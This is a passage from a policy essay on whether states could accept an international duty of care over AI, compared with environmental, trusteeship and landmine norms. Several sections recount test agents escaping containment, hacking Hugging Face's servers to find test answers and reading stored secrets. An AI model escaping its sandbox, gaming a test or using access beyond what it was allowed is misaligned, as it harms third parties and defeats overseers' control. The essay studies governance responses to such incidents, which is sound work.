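| General acceptance | Consensus at the UN in 2024; wide support for human control | No text that makes safety a duty of all states; American opposition | Not passed |
| Secondary institutions | UN panel and dialogue; a European treaty; a network of testing institutes | Almost no power to inspect or forbid | Partly passed |
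| Embedding in states | Laws in the EU, China and some American states | Protection mostly for each country's own public | Begun in a few places |
| Effect on older institutions | EU power over market access; one statement on nuclear weapons | Little change in how states treat sovereignty or rivalry | Not passed |

The result on the first test is the most open to dispute. Nearly every government now says that AI should be safe and that people should control it. Lawyers could add that states already owe one another a relevant duty, since the International Court of Justice held in 1949, in a case about mines in the Corfu Channel, that a state must not knowingly let its territory be used for acts contrary to other states' rights. That rule might well cover an AI agent that escapes from a laboratory and attacks a hospital abroad, at least if the laboratory's home government knew of the danger.

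But governments have been reluctant to apply the rule even to ordinary computer attacks. When a group of UN experts restated it for cyberspace in 2015, they listed it among voluntary norms. States generally share a concern about AI and a preference for safe AI. This concern is more widespread among governments than environmental concern was in 1967, but the duty is less definite than the environmental duty they accepted in 1972.

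AI's secondary institutions in 2026 are not far behind those for the environment in 1972. The UN panel can assess evidence and the Dialogue lets every country state its views. Neither can tell a state what to do, and their mandate covers only civilian AI, but UNEP also started with little power. The Council of Europe opened a binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. It protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but largely exempts national security. Nine governments and the EU began linking their AI safety institutes in 2024, and the network now concentrates on measurement. Its members dropped the word "safety" from its name, as the American and British institutes had already done with theirs.

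Embedding has gone less far than one might expect by now, given that governments have plenty of money and motive to build expertise in AI. Many have done so, but mostly to promote the industry. An environment ministry exists, at least in principle, to restrain other parts of government, and few countries have an AI body with that job. The European Commission's new powers are the main exception. If the Commission does investigate Anthropic and OpenAI, the American government's response will be useful evidence. It could object to the penalties and still accept a duty to prevent such escapes, but denying that Europe has any right to ask about them would be incompatible with that duty.

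The best evidence of any effect on older institutions comes from great power management. In November 2024 Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that human beings, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The two strongest states accepted a limit on their own use of AI for the sake of order between them. But the agreement was a sentence in a summit statement, with no means of checking compliance, and it covered something neither army was eager to do. It fits the pattern of the weapons treaties, in which governments accepted restraint most readily where they gave up little.

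## Which existing institutions a duty of care over AI would have to change

Many governments now agree that people should stay in control of AI, but they have not settled what a state owes other countries when its laboratories lose that control. Principle 21 of the Stockholm declaration is a useful model because it is short and widely accepted. Adapted to AI, it might read:

> States have the sovereign right to develop and use artificial intelligence under their own policies, and the responsibility to ensure that AI systems developed or operated under their jurisdiction or control do not gravely harm other states or people outside their borders.

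This draft lets every state build AI, but makes each government answerable for private laboratories, as Principle 21 does for private factories. It adds the word "gravely" because AI systems already cause small harms abroad every day, through bad advice and fraudulent messages, and no government could prevent them all. It includes "developed" because an AI system can do damage before its maker releases it.

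Some lawyers think states already have a duty like this. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that precaution is a general principle of international law and that, combined with the human right to life, it would oblige states to regulate AI that might cause human extinction. They acknowledge that lawyers still debate the principle's exact content. The International Court of Justice's opinion on nuclear weapons, quoted in a report by the Institut de Droit International (2023), is a firmer precedent. It confirmed that a duty like the one in Principle 21 is part of international law. Judges might extend that reasoning to AI, but governments have not yet accepted that it applies.

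### An agent that escapes

An incident in July 2026 shows how the duty might apply. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the AI agents escaped an environment meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data, to look for the test answers. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers.

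Hugging Face has its headquarters in New York, so this incident was largely American. Suppose instead that the laboratory is in country A and the agents break into a hospital network in country B, copy patient records and disable the computers for two days.

Country B would have to show grave harm, such as patients dying because surgeons had to cancel operations. The credentials and limited amount of private data that the agents actually took from Hugging Face would probably not be enough. Existing law has a lower threshold. In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, adopted articles on preventing "significant" harm across borders, but they cover only harm that arises through physical consequences, such as those of a chemical leak. Stolen data may not qualify. Walton, in *Duties Owed*, proposed applying liability for cross-border harm to minor cyber attacks by states.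 The AI duty would need to cover damage to computer systems explicitly.

It is less clear whether an escape that hurts nobody should count as a breach. Lawyers disagree about whether a state can breach a duty of prevention before any damage occurs. Waiting for damage would be unwise with AI, because the same lapse could cause only embarrassment or could paralyse a hospital, depending on what the agent was looking for. Country B should therefore be able to complain about careless containment whenever it creates a serious risk of grave harm.

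Country B would also have to prove where the harm came from. *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (International Law Blog, 2026) distinguishes factual causation (whether the harm would have happened anyway) from legal causation (whether the link was direct and foreseeable enough to justify holding someone responsible). Factual causation is simple once investigators know whose agents were involved, but the victim may not be able to find out, especially if the company that ran them keeps quiet. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first disclosure that Hugging Face had already detected and stopped the intrusion by the time the two companies' security teams made contact. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion publicly on 16 July, but OpenAI's monitoring did not raise the alarm until 19 July, and its staff made the connection to the intrusion a day later.

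In the example, the best evidence would be in the laboratory's logs in country A. In the Corfu Channel case, the International Court of Justice let the victim state rely more freely on inference because another state controlled the territory where the evidence was. A similar rule would suit AI. Once country B had shown that the agents probably came from country A, country A would have to produce the records or offer a better explanation.

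In 2024 a government could have said that nobody expected an AI agent to break into a stranger's computers to cheat on a test. Axios reports that within weeks of the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta also said their models had hacked real systems during testing. A government would now struggle to call such an escape unforeseeable.

### How much care a state owes

Principle 21 is usually understood as a duty of due diligence, so a careful state does not breach it merely because an accident happens. *Handle with Care* (Coco and Dias, 2023) examines how existing due diligence duties apply to AI. According to *Due diligence in international law* (Besson, 2023), the standard of care depends on factors including a state's knowledge of the risk, its capacity to act, its control over the source, and how likely and severe the harm is. Most of these factors point to a high standard for any country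 with a leading AI laboratory.

The weak point of such a duty is that a government may not know about the danger. In late May, one team at OpenAI noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. The managers who handled a related security incident in early July did not understand how significant the agents' behavior was, and testing resumed. If a company's own managers can miss such a warning, its government will probably miss it too. Country A could then plead ignorance, unless diligence includes a duty to find out. At a minimum, country A should set containment rules for dangerous tests and check that laboratories follow them. It should also require laboratories to report escapes, and it should warn country B promptly.

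Even if Country A did all this, an agent might still escape and leave the hospital with losses that were nobody's fault. The International Law Commission addressed such losses separately in its principles on the allocation of loss, which were finalised in 2006, according to the United Nations, and favour making the operator pay without proof of fault. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) finds that compensation arrangements for AI remain underdeveloped, especially when the harm crosses borders. Making laboratories pay would encourage caution, though no laboratory could pay for a true catastrophe.

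The European Union may already be in country B's position. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic whether the summer's breaches had hit any organisations based in the EU. If the draft duty had a research exemption like the one in the EU's AI Act, it might exclude the case described here.

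### How the duty would affect older institutions

| Institution | Effect of environmental stewardship, according to Falkner | Likely effect of the draft AI duty |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty | Weakened its strictest readings | Needs reinterpretation |
| Market | Added some limits | Needs reinterpretation |
| Balance of power | Little or none | Conflicts |
| War | Little or none | Conflicts, unless lawful force is exempt |
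| Great power management | Little or none | Mostly fits |

Each state would keep its right to develop AI. The main change to sovereignty would be that foreign governments could ask what goes on inside a private laboratory's computers. Assigning responsibility by territory would be a bigger problem than it is for a smokestack, which stands in one country, because a laboratory in one country can rent computers in another to serve customers in a third. Several states might then be responsible, and each could blame the others.

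Control can also end altogether when a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because anyone can then copy and run it. OpenAI expects openly available models to soon match the abilities of its escaped agents. The duty would have to apply to the decision to publish, since the home state can do little afterwards.

A duty of care over AI would change the market by requiring governments to delay some profitable products. Governments might also refuse AI services from countries that neglect this duty, much as members of the Montreal Protocol banned CFC imports from non-members. Environmental stewardship has already made such restrictions familiar, and a few companies would bear most of the initial cost. But these companies are very rich, and their home governments regard them as national assets.

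The conflict with the balance of power is much sharper. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, writes that the United States and China both see AI as potentially decisive for future military advantage. If one of them delays a model to make it safer, it may fear that the other will use the time to catch up. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China largely for this reason. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that disputes over chips and export controls were still unresolved when the two presidents met in November. New American curbs on AI chips are further straining their truce, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026). Chinese officials might well suspect that a safety rule was another way to hold China back, just as many developing countries suspected before Stockholm that environmental rules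 were a way to hold them back.

War conflicts with the draft more directly. Armies buy weapons to harm an enemy gravely, so a literal reading would forbid much military AI. Governments would insist on an exception for force that international law permits, such as self-defence. The duty could still cover a military system that its operators lose control of. It would also fit Boutin's *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* (2022), whose analysis includes a state's responsibility for failing to make AI systems comply with international law when it develops or buys them.

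Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2026 that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). "Involved" could mean choosing the target or merely pressing a button. An exception for lawful force also wouldn't help a government tell an accident from an attack. A government could mistake a rival's escaped agent for an act of war, or pass off its own attack as an escape.

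Great power management is the existing institution that fits AI best. *Great power management in international society* (Cui and Buzan, 2016) traces how its functions extended from traditional to non-traditional security, which includes dangers other than military attack. The United States and China are home to most of the leading AI laboratories, so the strongest states in world politics are also the strongest in AI. Bernstein found no such match for the environment. In September 2026 the two countries agreed to hold a dialogue on AI risks and benefits and to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces.

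Other countries might still object to being managed. Countries without advanced laboratories would want assurance that the strongest states would keep their side of the bargain, which the nuclear powers have not done on disarmament.

### The main difference from the environment

Environmental stewardship probably spread more easily because it left war and the balance of power almost untouched. Generals seldom had reason to oppose a pollution law, even if a finance minister did. Where environmental rules did affect armies, governments could exempt them. A military exemption for AI would leave a much larger gap, because the same general-purpose model can write software for a bank and search for weaknesses in an enemy's network.

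Even people who want to slow AI development worry about their rivals. In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic announced a precautionary slowdown, but warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead and create a national security risk. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) quotes Trump's view that "whoever wins with AI wins". Sarah Kreps, a technology policy expert at Cornell University, told ABC News that the United States and China both want to avoid a catastrophe, but that strong joint action is very difficult because both value AI as a way to compete.

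The conflict is smaller if the duty requires containment rather than restraint. A badly secured laboratory gives its country no military advantage, so two rivals could both secure their laboratories and go on competing. But containment also slows research. In July OpenAI accepted strict controls "at the cost of research velocity", and it later delayed some of its most advanced training. A government in a close race would resent such delays. If safe development required a long pause, the duty would conflict fully with the balance of power.

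Harm from AI is also harder to see than environmental damage. People could notice dead fish or look at a picture of the ozone hole, whereas OpenAI's agents operated for weeks inside systems that even the systems' owners did not fully understand. But a break-in has a date and a victim, so a serious AI accident might change public opinion faster than gradual warming has.

Verification is harder for similar reasons. Scientists can measure CFCs in the air without entering a factory, but no instrument outside a laboratory can show how well the laboratory contains its AI agents. Inspectors could count chips and find large data centres, but to judge safety they would need access to models and records that companies and armies want to keep secret. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, expect adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides to be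 very difficult.

AI companies control more of the knowledge needed to regulate them than polluters usually did. A government that wanted to regulate power stations could hire engineers who understood them, but many of the people who best understand frontier AI work for the laboratories. Bremmer and Suleyman (2023), in *The AI Power Paradox*, therefore want technology companies to take part in international governance alongside states. Suleyman was running an AI company at the time, so he had an interest in this proposal, but governments would struggle to supervise the laboratories without their help.

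### Why agreement may still be possible

Like CFCs and unlike coal, the most capable AI models come from a small number of companies. Those companies depend on advanced chips from very few suppliers, and the United States, Japan and the Netherlands have shown that governments can restrict exports of chips and the machines that make them. But the number of companies able to build a model of any given level of danger may grow. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model of fixed ability falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that takes US$1 billion of computing to train today would take US$10 million in four years. A duty of care that began with a few laboratories would later have to cover many more.

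Loss of control also threatens the developer and its home country. Axios reports that OpenAI's agents broke into the company's own systems and could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for a security monitoring tool. In this respect the danger is more like ozone loss than acid rain, because a developer cannot count on the harm falling only on other countries.

This shared danger motivates only leaders who believe in it, and analysts who spoke to ABC News disagreed about how likely a catastrophe is. The developer also keeps most of the profit and prestige while everyone shares the danger, so it may accept a risk that the rest of the world would refuse.

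Governments could begin with a shallower duty to report serious incidents and answer questions about them, much as they did for nuclear accidents after Chernobyl. Reporting would reveal few secrets and hardly slow anyone down, and it might keep a government from mistaking an accident for an attack. In the example, country B would learn who owned the agents as soon as country A knew, though the duty would not compensate the hospital. The arrangement would work only if laboratories had to inform their own government.

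The channel between the United States and China is an early version of this duty, although it covers only two countries. A deeper agreement looks distant. In Shenzhen in November, Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on AI safety, but Trump remained opposed to global rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The climate convention also shows that a shallow start does not guarantee a deeper agreement.

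### What the proposed AI bodies would require of states

Proposals for international AI bodies differ mainly in the duties they assume states will accept. Ho and colleagues describe four possible bodies. Bremmer and Suleyman suggest a scientific panel, an arms control arrangement between the United States and China, and a board to respond when AI threatens stability. In 2023, a group led by Robert Trager proposed an organisation to certify whether countries supervise civilian AI properly.

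| Proposed body | Precedents | Duty it presupposes | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | UN climate panel (IPCC) | Share evidence and consider it | Politics and limited science |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Civil aviation and nuclear energy agencies | Apply common safety standards and perhaps accept monitoring | Persuading states to join and keeping standards current |
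| Frontier AI Collaborative | Gavi, the vaccine alliance; the nuclear authority proposed in 1946 | Share access and benefits | Spreading dangerous abilities |
| AI Safety Project | CERN, the European physics laboratory | Support joint research and help it gain access to models | Companies' secrecy |
| US–China arms control | Cold War treaties | Limit one's own AI in return for limits on a rival's | Distrust and verification |
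| Certification of countries | Civil aviation audits | Supervise laboratories and restrict trade with countries that do not | Great powers judging one another |

The commission requires the least change, and the UN's scientific panel already does part of its work. Certification comes closest to the draft duty, because it would test whether each state supervises the laboratories under its jurisdiction. Members could enforce it with trade restrictions like the Montreal Protocol's, refusing AI products from countries that failed the test and no longer selling them advanced chips. That might persuade a small country to improve its rules, but it would be much less effective against the United States or China. Neither is likely to let the other certify its regulators.

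Most countries have no leading laboratory, so they might see a safety regime as a way for rich countries to keep a valuable technology to themselves. By sharing access to its models, the collaborative could give them a reason to join, as the Multilateral Fund did for poorer countries under the ozone treaty. Ho and colleagues warn that shared access could also spread dangerous abilities, so the collaborative would probably have to offer supervised use of its models without releasing the weights.

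None of the four bodies would necessarily require states to stop making AI more capable. An arms control agreement might, and the proposed ban on superintelligence would. Both assume a duty of restraint, so they depend on the two rivals trusting each other, or at least checking each other's laboratories. A duty to contain and report could begin with much less trust.

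## How fast deep norms form compared with AI progress

Governments would have to accept even a modest duty to contain AI agents and report their escapes, and states have usually taken decades to accept a deep norm. AI laboratories release stronger models every few months. The history of environmental stewardship gives some idea of how large this mismatch is, but the estimate depends heavily on which part of that history one measures.

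### The environmental intervals

| From | To | Years | What took the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bern conference, 1913 | Stockholm declaration, 1972 | 59 | Mostly waiting for public demand |
| UN decision to hold a conference, 1968 | Stockholm declaration, 1972 | 4 | Diplomacy |
| Stockholm declaration, 1972 | Rio conference, 1992 | 20 | Winning over developing countries and building treaties |

The 59 years are poor evidence of how fast diplomats can work, because for most of that time nobody was negotiating a general duty. Governments needed only four years to prepare the conference once the General Assembly had decided to hold it, and they spent much of that time on national reports and on reassuring countries such as Brazil. Drafting the declaration took 13 months. A norm with mass support from the start might form much faster, but one without it could take longer than 59 years.

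None of these intervals includes the time a norm takes to become deep. In 2026, 54 years after Stockholm, the environmental duty still only partly passes the tests of embedding and of changing older institutions.

### Why Falkner calls the change both rapid and slow

In his 2021 book, Falkner calls the greening of international society "comparatively rapid", but that September he told E-International Relations that it had been "a fairly slow process".

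In the book, Falkner compares environmental stewardship with other changes in the foundations of international society. Sovereignty, territoriality, diplomacy and the balance of power have been in place since the seventeenth century, and few new principles have joined them. By that standard, 20 years from the first declaration to universal recognition is quick, and Falkner thinks the twentieth century produced few comparable changes. In the interview, he counted from 1913 and was asked how the norm would develop next, so he had in mind how little it had done to stop environmental damage. He concedes in the book, too, that his story of progress looks less persuasive beside the worsening state of the planet.

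The two descriptions are therefore compatible. For AI, how fast a norm forms relative to the problem matters more than how fast it forms relative to other norms. A duty of care could form faster than any earlier primary institution and still come too late to prevent a disaster. But Falkner hoped that understanding how environmental norms had changed would help people speed up such changes in future.

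### Trusteeship

Colonial trusteeship took longer to win acceptance and then collapsed quickly. Friedner Parrat traces the idea to Britain in the late eighteenth century, when critics of the East India Company argued that anyone who governed India had to do so for the benefit of its people. For about a century the idea remained mainly British, and British officials applied it unevenly. At the Berlin conference of 1884–5, where colonial powers agreed on rules for dividing up Africa, 14 states pledged to protect African peoples and improve their condition.

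Despite this undertaking, King Leopold II of Belgium ran the Congo Free State as a private estate, with forced labour, torture and murder. Britain protested, citing the Berlin text. Belgium did not take the territory from him until 1908, so the acknowledged duty took 23 years, and sustained pressure from the dominant power of the day, to have much effect on its worst violator.

The League of Nations set up a system to administer trusteeship after the First World War, and the UN Charter renewed it in 1945. Only 15 years later, the General Assembly declared that colonised peoples had a right to independence. Historians usually date the end of trusteeship as a primary institution to around 1960, although the UN's Trusteeship Council operated until 1994. Basu Mellish places the wider change, from a world of colonial empires to one of nation states, between 1945 and 1970.

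Leaders of colonised peoples made two arguments against trusteeship. The first was that the colonial powers exploited the people they claimed to care for, a problem that better administration might in theory have fixed. The second was that no people was too immature to govern itself. Once most states accepted the second argument, trusteeship had no justification left.

*Evolution of the International Trusteeship System* finds scholars sharply divided over when the system's principles began and groups their views into four theories. An earlier origin would mean the norm formed even more slowly. In either case, it took generations to form and little more than one to fall. It was also vulnerable because the people under tutelage had never agreed to it. Countries without advanced AI laboratories might similarly turn against a duty of care that mainly let a few powerful states supervise everyone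 else. A duty like the one in Principle 21, however, would bind the powerful states first.

### The landmine ban

The ban on anti-personnel landmines shows how fast states can move when their goal is narrow. Several humanitarian groups founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised other governments by inviting them back to Ottawa within 14 months to sign a treaty they had not yet negotiated. According to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), 122 countries signed it on 3 and 4 December 1997. It came into force in 1999. The mine-clearance charity MAG says the treaty inspired the 2008 convention against cluster munitions.

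The treaty bans one kind of weapon, mines that are set off by their victims, and most armies could manage without them. Canada and its partners negotiated it outside the UN's disarmament conference, where any member could have blocked it. They went ahead without Russia, China or the United States, which argued that it still needed mines in Korea. This made the treaty quick to negotiate but left out several of the armies most likely to use mines.

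The Mine Ban Treaty had 166 parties before the recent withdrawals (Abramson, *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, 2026). Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, followed by Finland and Poland in early 2026. All five are near Russia and gave its invasion of Ukraine as their reason. Abramson calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. Ukraine has announced that it is suspending the treaty, although the treaty does not allow suspension. Human Rights Watch's *Leaving the Landmine Ban Treaty Puts Civilians at Risk* (2025) argues that the withdrawals are more about showing resolve than gaining a useful defence.

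The withdrawals resemble the start of decay in Friedner Parrat's model, when governments dispute a treaty more openly than the principle behind it. In *Finland’s withdrawal from Ottawa Convention to take effect*, Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs affirms the country's commitment to the treaty's humanitarian aims and promises more support for mine clearance. Yet Abramson reports that Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to start making mines again, so their conduct has changed more than their language.

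Stohl, in *Undermining a Landmark Landmine Convention*, calls the exits an erosion of a 30-year global norm. That seems fair, but "collapse" would be too strong, since ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that 162 countries are still bound and that Lebanon, Tonga and the Marshall Islands have joined. The ban has held in most places but failed in countries that fear an invasion. This is discouraging for AI, because the governments with the most capable laboratories are also the ones most worried about falling behind a rival.

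### If AI followed the environmental timetable

If a duty of care over AI formed as fast as the environmental duty did, the date when it would form depends on which year in the environmental history we match with 2023, when governments first met at Bletchley to discuss dangerous AI.

| 2023 matches | Reason for the match | General declaration of a duty | Universal acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968 | Governments had agreed to take up the problem | 2027 | 2047 |
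| 1972 | Governments had declared something together | 2023 | 2043 |
| 1913 | A few governments had met, with little public pressure | 2082 | 2102 |

In the first row, reaching a declaration takes four years and reaching universal acceptance takes another 20. The second row includes only the 20 years from Stockholm to Rio. The third includes 59 years followed by another 20, for a total of 79.

Matching 2023 with 1972 is too generous, because the Bletchley declaration has no equivalent of the Stockholm sentence about the duty of all governments. The year 1968 fits the mood of 2023 fairly well, but the General Assembly also decided that year to hold a conference open to the whole UN, and no such decision followed Bletchley. The lack of a mass movement makes 2023 look more like 1913, although AI already had far more money and political attention than the environment did then. One could also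 match 1968 with 2026, when Finland and Norway took up much the same role as Sweden had. That would put an equivalent of the Stockholm declaration in 2030 and universal acceptance in 2050.

These dates are illustrations, not forecasts. A forecast would need some reason to think that the new norm would form in the same way and at the same speed, and a single case cannot provide one. Changing the matched year from 1972 to 1913 moves the date of universal acceptance by 59 years. The environmental dates also come from a norm that succeeded. In 1975 the General Assembly declared that states should protect people from the misuse of science and technology, but 51 years later no general duty has followed, so a timetable based on that declaration would have no end date.

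The arithmetic is still a useful check on optimism. António Guterres wants a global framework for AI risks by late 2027, which happens to agree with the first row. But a framework agreed then would be closer to the 1972 Stockholm conference than to the 1992 Rio summit, and even the most generous match puts universal acceptance in the 2040s.

### How fast AI is advancing

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested the hacking abilities of AI models since 2023. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published by the institute, describes a simulated 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The institute estimates that the attack would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginners'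 exercises.

The institute then built harder simulations, the hardest of which, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026), published on 1 December, reports that the two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it 12 times out of 12, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The institute had expected the test to last "for a lot longer", according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026).

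The testers had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models some extra access, so the results do not show how often a real attack would succeed. They are better evidence of how fast AI is progressing, because the December network was much better protected than the one that most attempts had failed to take over in April, less than eight months earlier.

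The institute has also struggled to estimate the rate of improvement. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that in November 2025 the institute thought cyber capability was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened this to 4.7 months, and models released since then have done better still. Over the four years it took to prepare the Stockholm declaration, capability would grow 64-fold at the first rate and about 1,200-fold at the second. The recent jump may turn out to be an exception, so neither number is a prediction. But negotiators who started work today could not know, even roughly, what kind of system their text would have to cover when they finished.

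Progress also reduces the computing power needed for existing abilities. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a laboratory could match today's models with a sixth of the computing power after one year, and less than a thousandth after four.

Two founders of Google DeepMind expect a larger change soon. In November 2026, Shane Legg gave a provisional 65% chance that "Minimal AGI" will arrive before 2028, as Digg reported. He roughly means an AI that can do the mental tasks people typically can. Demis Hassabis defines AGI more strictly, as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. In October 2026, he reportedly expected one within two to three years, or by late 2029.

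Both men work for a company that gains from high expectations of AI, though Legg has given dates around 2028 for more than a decade, since long before there were many AI products to sell. If they are even roughly right, such systems will exist well before any of the dates for universal acceptance. Only a declaration in 2027 would probably come before them. But a duty of care could be useful before AGI exists, and the break-in at Hugging Face by AI agents in July 2026 is one reason governments might already want one.

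### Whether AI's effects will come as quickly

Better models take time to change society. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly but think that people and organisations will determine how fast it transforms society. They give the example of medicine, where AI may well find promising drugs sooner, but clinical trials would still take years unless regulators found safe ways to shorten them.

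They also question how much the test results prove. They think AI has improved rapidly at tasks with easily checked answers, but much less at open-ended work. Many forecasts of explosive progress assume that AI will automate AI research. When Kapoor and his colleagues tested whether AI agents could do such research on their own, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. They take the possibility of automated research seriously enough to plan regular tests with newer models.

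If they are right, governments have more time to deal with AI's effects on jobs, schools or medicine, because those effects depend on millions of decisions to adopt it. The argument is less reassuring about accidents. OpenAI's agents were able to break into Hugging Face's servers without Hugging Face adopting them first. A laboratory can create this kind of danger during a test, before it has sold the model to anyone.

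Institutions can still limit the damage from such an escape. A hospital with good backups and well-protected systems would suffer less from a break-in, whoever was responsible. Kapoor and colleagues call such resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks, and they expect highly capable models to remain widely available. Their view supports strengthening the possible victims while the norm forms, and also suggests that the norm has more time to form.

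### What could speed up a norm

Diplomats working on AI are well ahead of where environmental diplomats were in 1968, because the UN already has a scientific panel and an annual dialogue on AI. The dialogue's second session is due in New York in 2027, and governments could adopt a declaration there without first organising a conference. That would save perhaps a year or two, but it would not create public demand, which took most of the 59 years to build.

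A shock could have a much larger effect. Just five months after the Chernobyl accident of April 1986, states adopted a convention on early warning of nuclear accidents. A similar response may have started on a smaller scale with AI. Within three months of the Hugging Face break-in, Finland had published the Call for Control, and the United States and China had agreed to set up their channel for AI incidents.

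Shocks seem to work best for shallow duties. The convention on nuclear safety, under which governments agree to regulate their own reactors properly, came eight years after the one on early warning. A shock can also divide states. Falkner fears severe warming might do this, and an AI accident could do it faster. If a Chinese AI agent disabled American hospitals, or an American one disabled Chinese hospitals, the public might first demand retaliation.

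Having only a few companies at the frontier should help for a while, as having few producers helped with the ozone layer, but this advantage will not last if efficiency improves sixfold each year. Within four years, a treaty designed for a few rich companies might have to cover universities, small firms and criminals. This is a good reason to start early and to doubt that an agreement among today's frontier companies would be enough.

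### What could slow it down

Rivalry is likely to be the largest obstacle. The landmine campaign could leave out the great powers and still protect many civilians, because Canada's promise not to lay mines was valuable whatever the United States did. This approach would work much less well for AI. A declaration by 150 countries without leading laboratories might create some pressure, but it would not restrain any frontier model. AI campaigners therefore cannot save time as the landmine campaign did, by going ahead without the great powers.

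Disputed evidence could also delay agreement. Governments do not always wait for certainty, and in 1987 they agreed to cut CFCs before scientists had fully explained the ozone hole. But the basic chemistry of ozone loss had not changed since 1974, whereas a finding about AI may describe a model that companies have already replaced. A sceptical government can also dismiss each test because its conditions are artificial. By the time testers have made the conditions more realistic, governments are arguing about a newer model.

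The same problem affects legal texts. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no specific rules for general-purpose models. Lawmakers had to add them after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and the Commission gained its powers to enforce them in August 2026. The process took more than five years, even though the EU has a parliament, a court and a civil service. A treaty among nearly 200 states would have none of these institutions.

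A general duty avoids some of this difficulty because it does not have to name any particular technology. Principle 21 does not mention greenhouse gases, but 53 years later the International Court of Justice applied the duty descended from it to greenhouse gas emissions. A short rule requiring states to prevent grave harm from AI under their control could outlast many generations of models. The technical limits would then belong in documents that governments can revise easily.

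### Whether treaties can come first

States can make a treaty before a deep norm forms. They agreed to the Montreal Protocol five years before Rio because its benefits were large and its costs fairly low, though the environmental duty was not yet universal. The convention on early warning of nuclear accidents, made after Chernobyl, did not depend on any general duty of care over technology.

English School theory can easily explain this, because a new treaty can rest on older primary institutions. The American–Chinese channel for AI incidents, for example, needs diplomacy and some great power management, both of which already exist. Neither government has to believe in technology stewardship to see why a warning would be useful. Similar motives could support an agreement on reporting escapes or securing laboratories. Judging by past agreements, these could take between a few months and a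 few years, which is fast enough to matter even if Legg and Hassabis are right.

A treaty of this kind could also help the deeper norm form, because the parties would have to appoint officials, write domestic rules and explain their failures to one another. After Stockholm, such routines helped make environmental protection a normal task of government in countries where few people had demanded it. But writing down expectations too early is risky, because the gap that Friedner Parrat expects between written rules and practice could open within months with AI. Majority voting like the Montreal Protocol's would help keep the rules current, but governments would be much more cautious about letting others vote on their most valuable technology.

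The greater weakness of a treaty without a deep norm is that it depends on the interests that produced it. The Baltic states left the landmine ban when their view of the Russian threat changed, and they had to give only six months' notice. A deeper norm would not have forced them to stay, but such a norm can still apply to a state after it leaves a treaty. When the United States gave up its climate treaties, other governments could still appeal to the customary duty the Court had confirmed. If China or the United States stopped answering messages about AI incidents, the other would lose a useful source of warnings and have no comparable duty to invoke.
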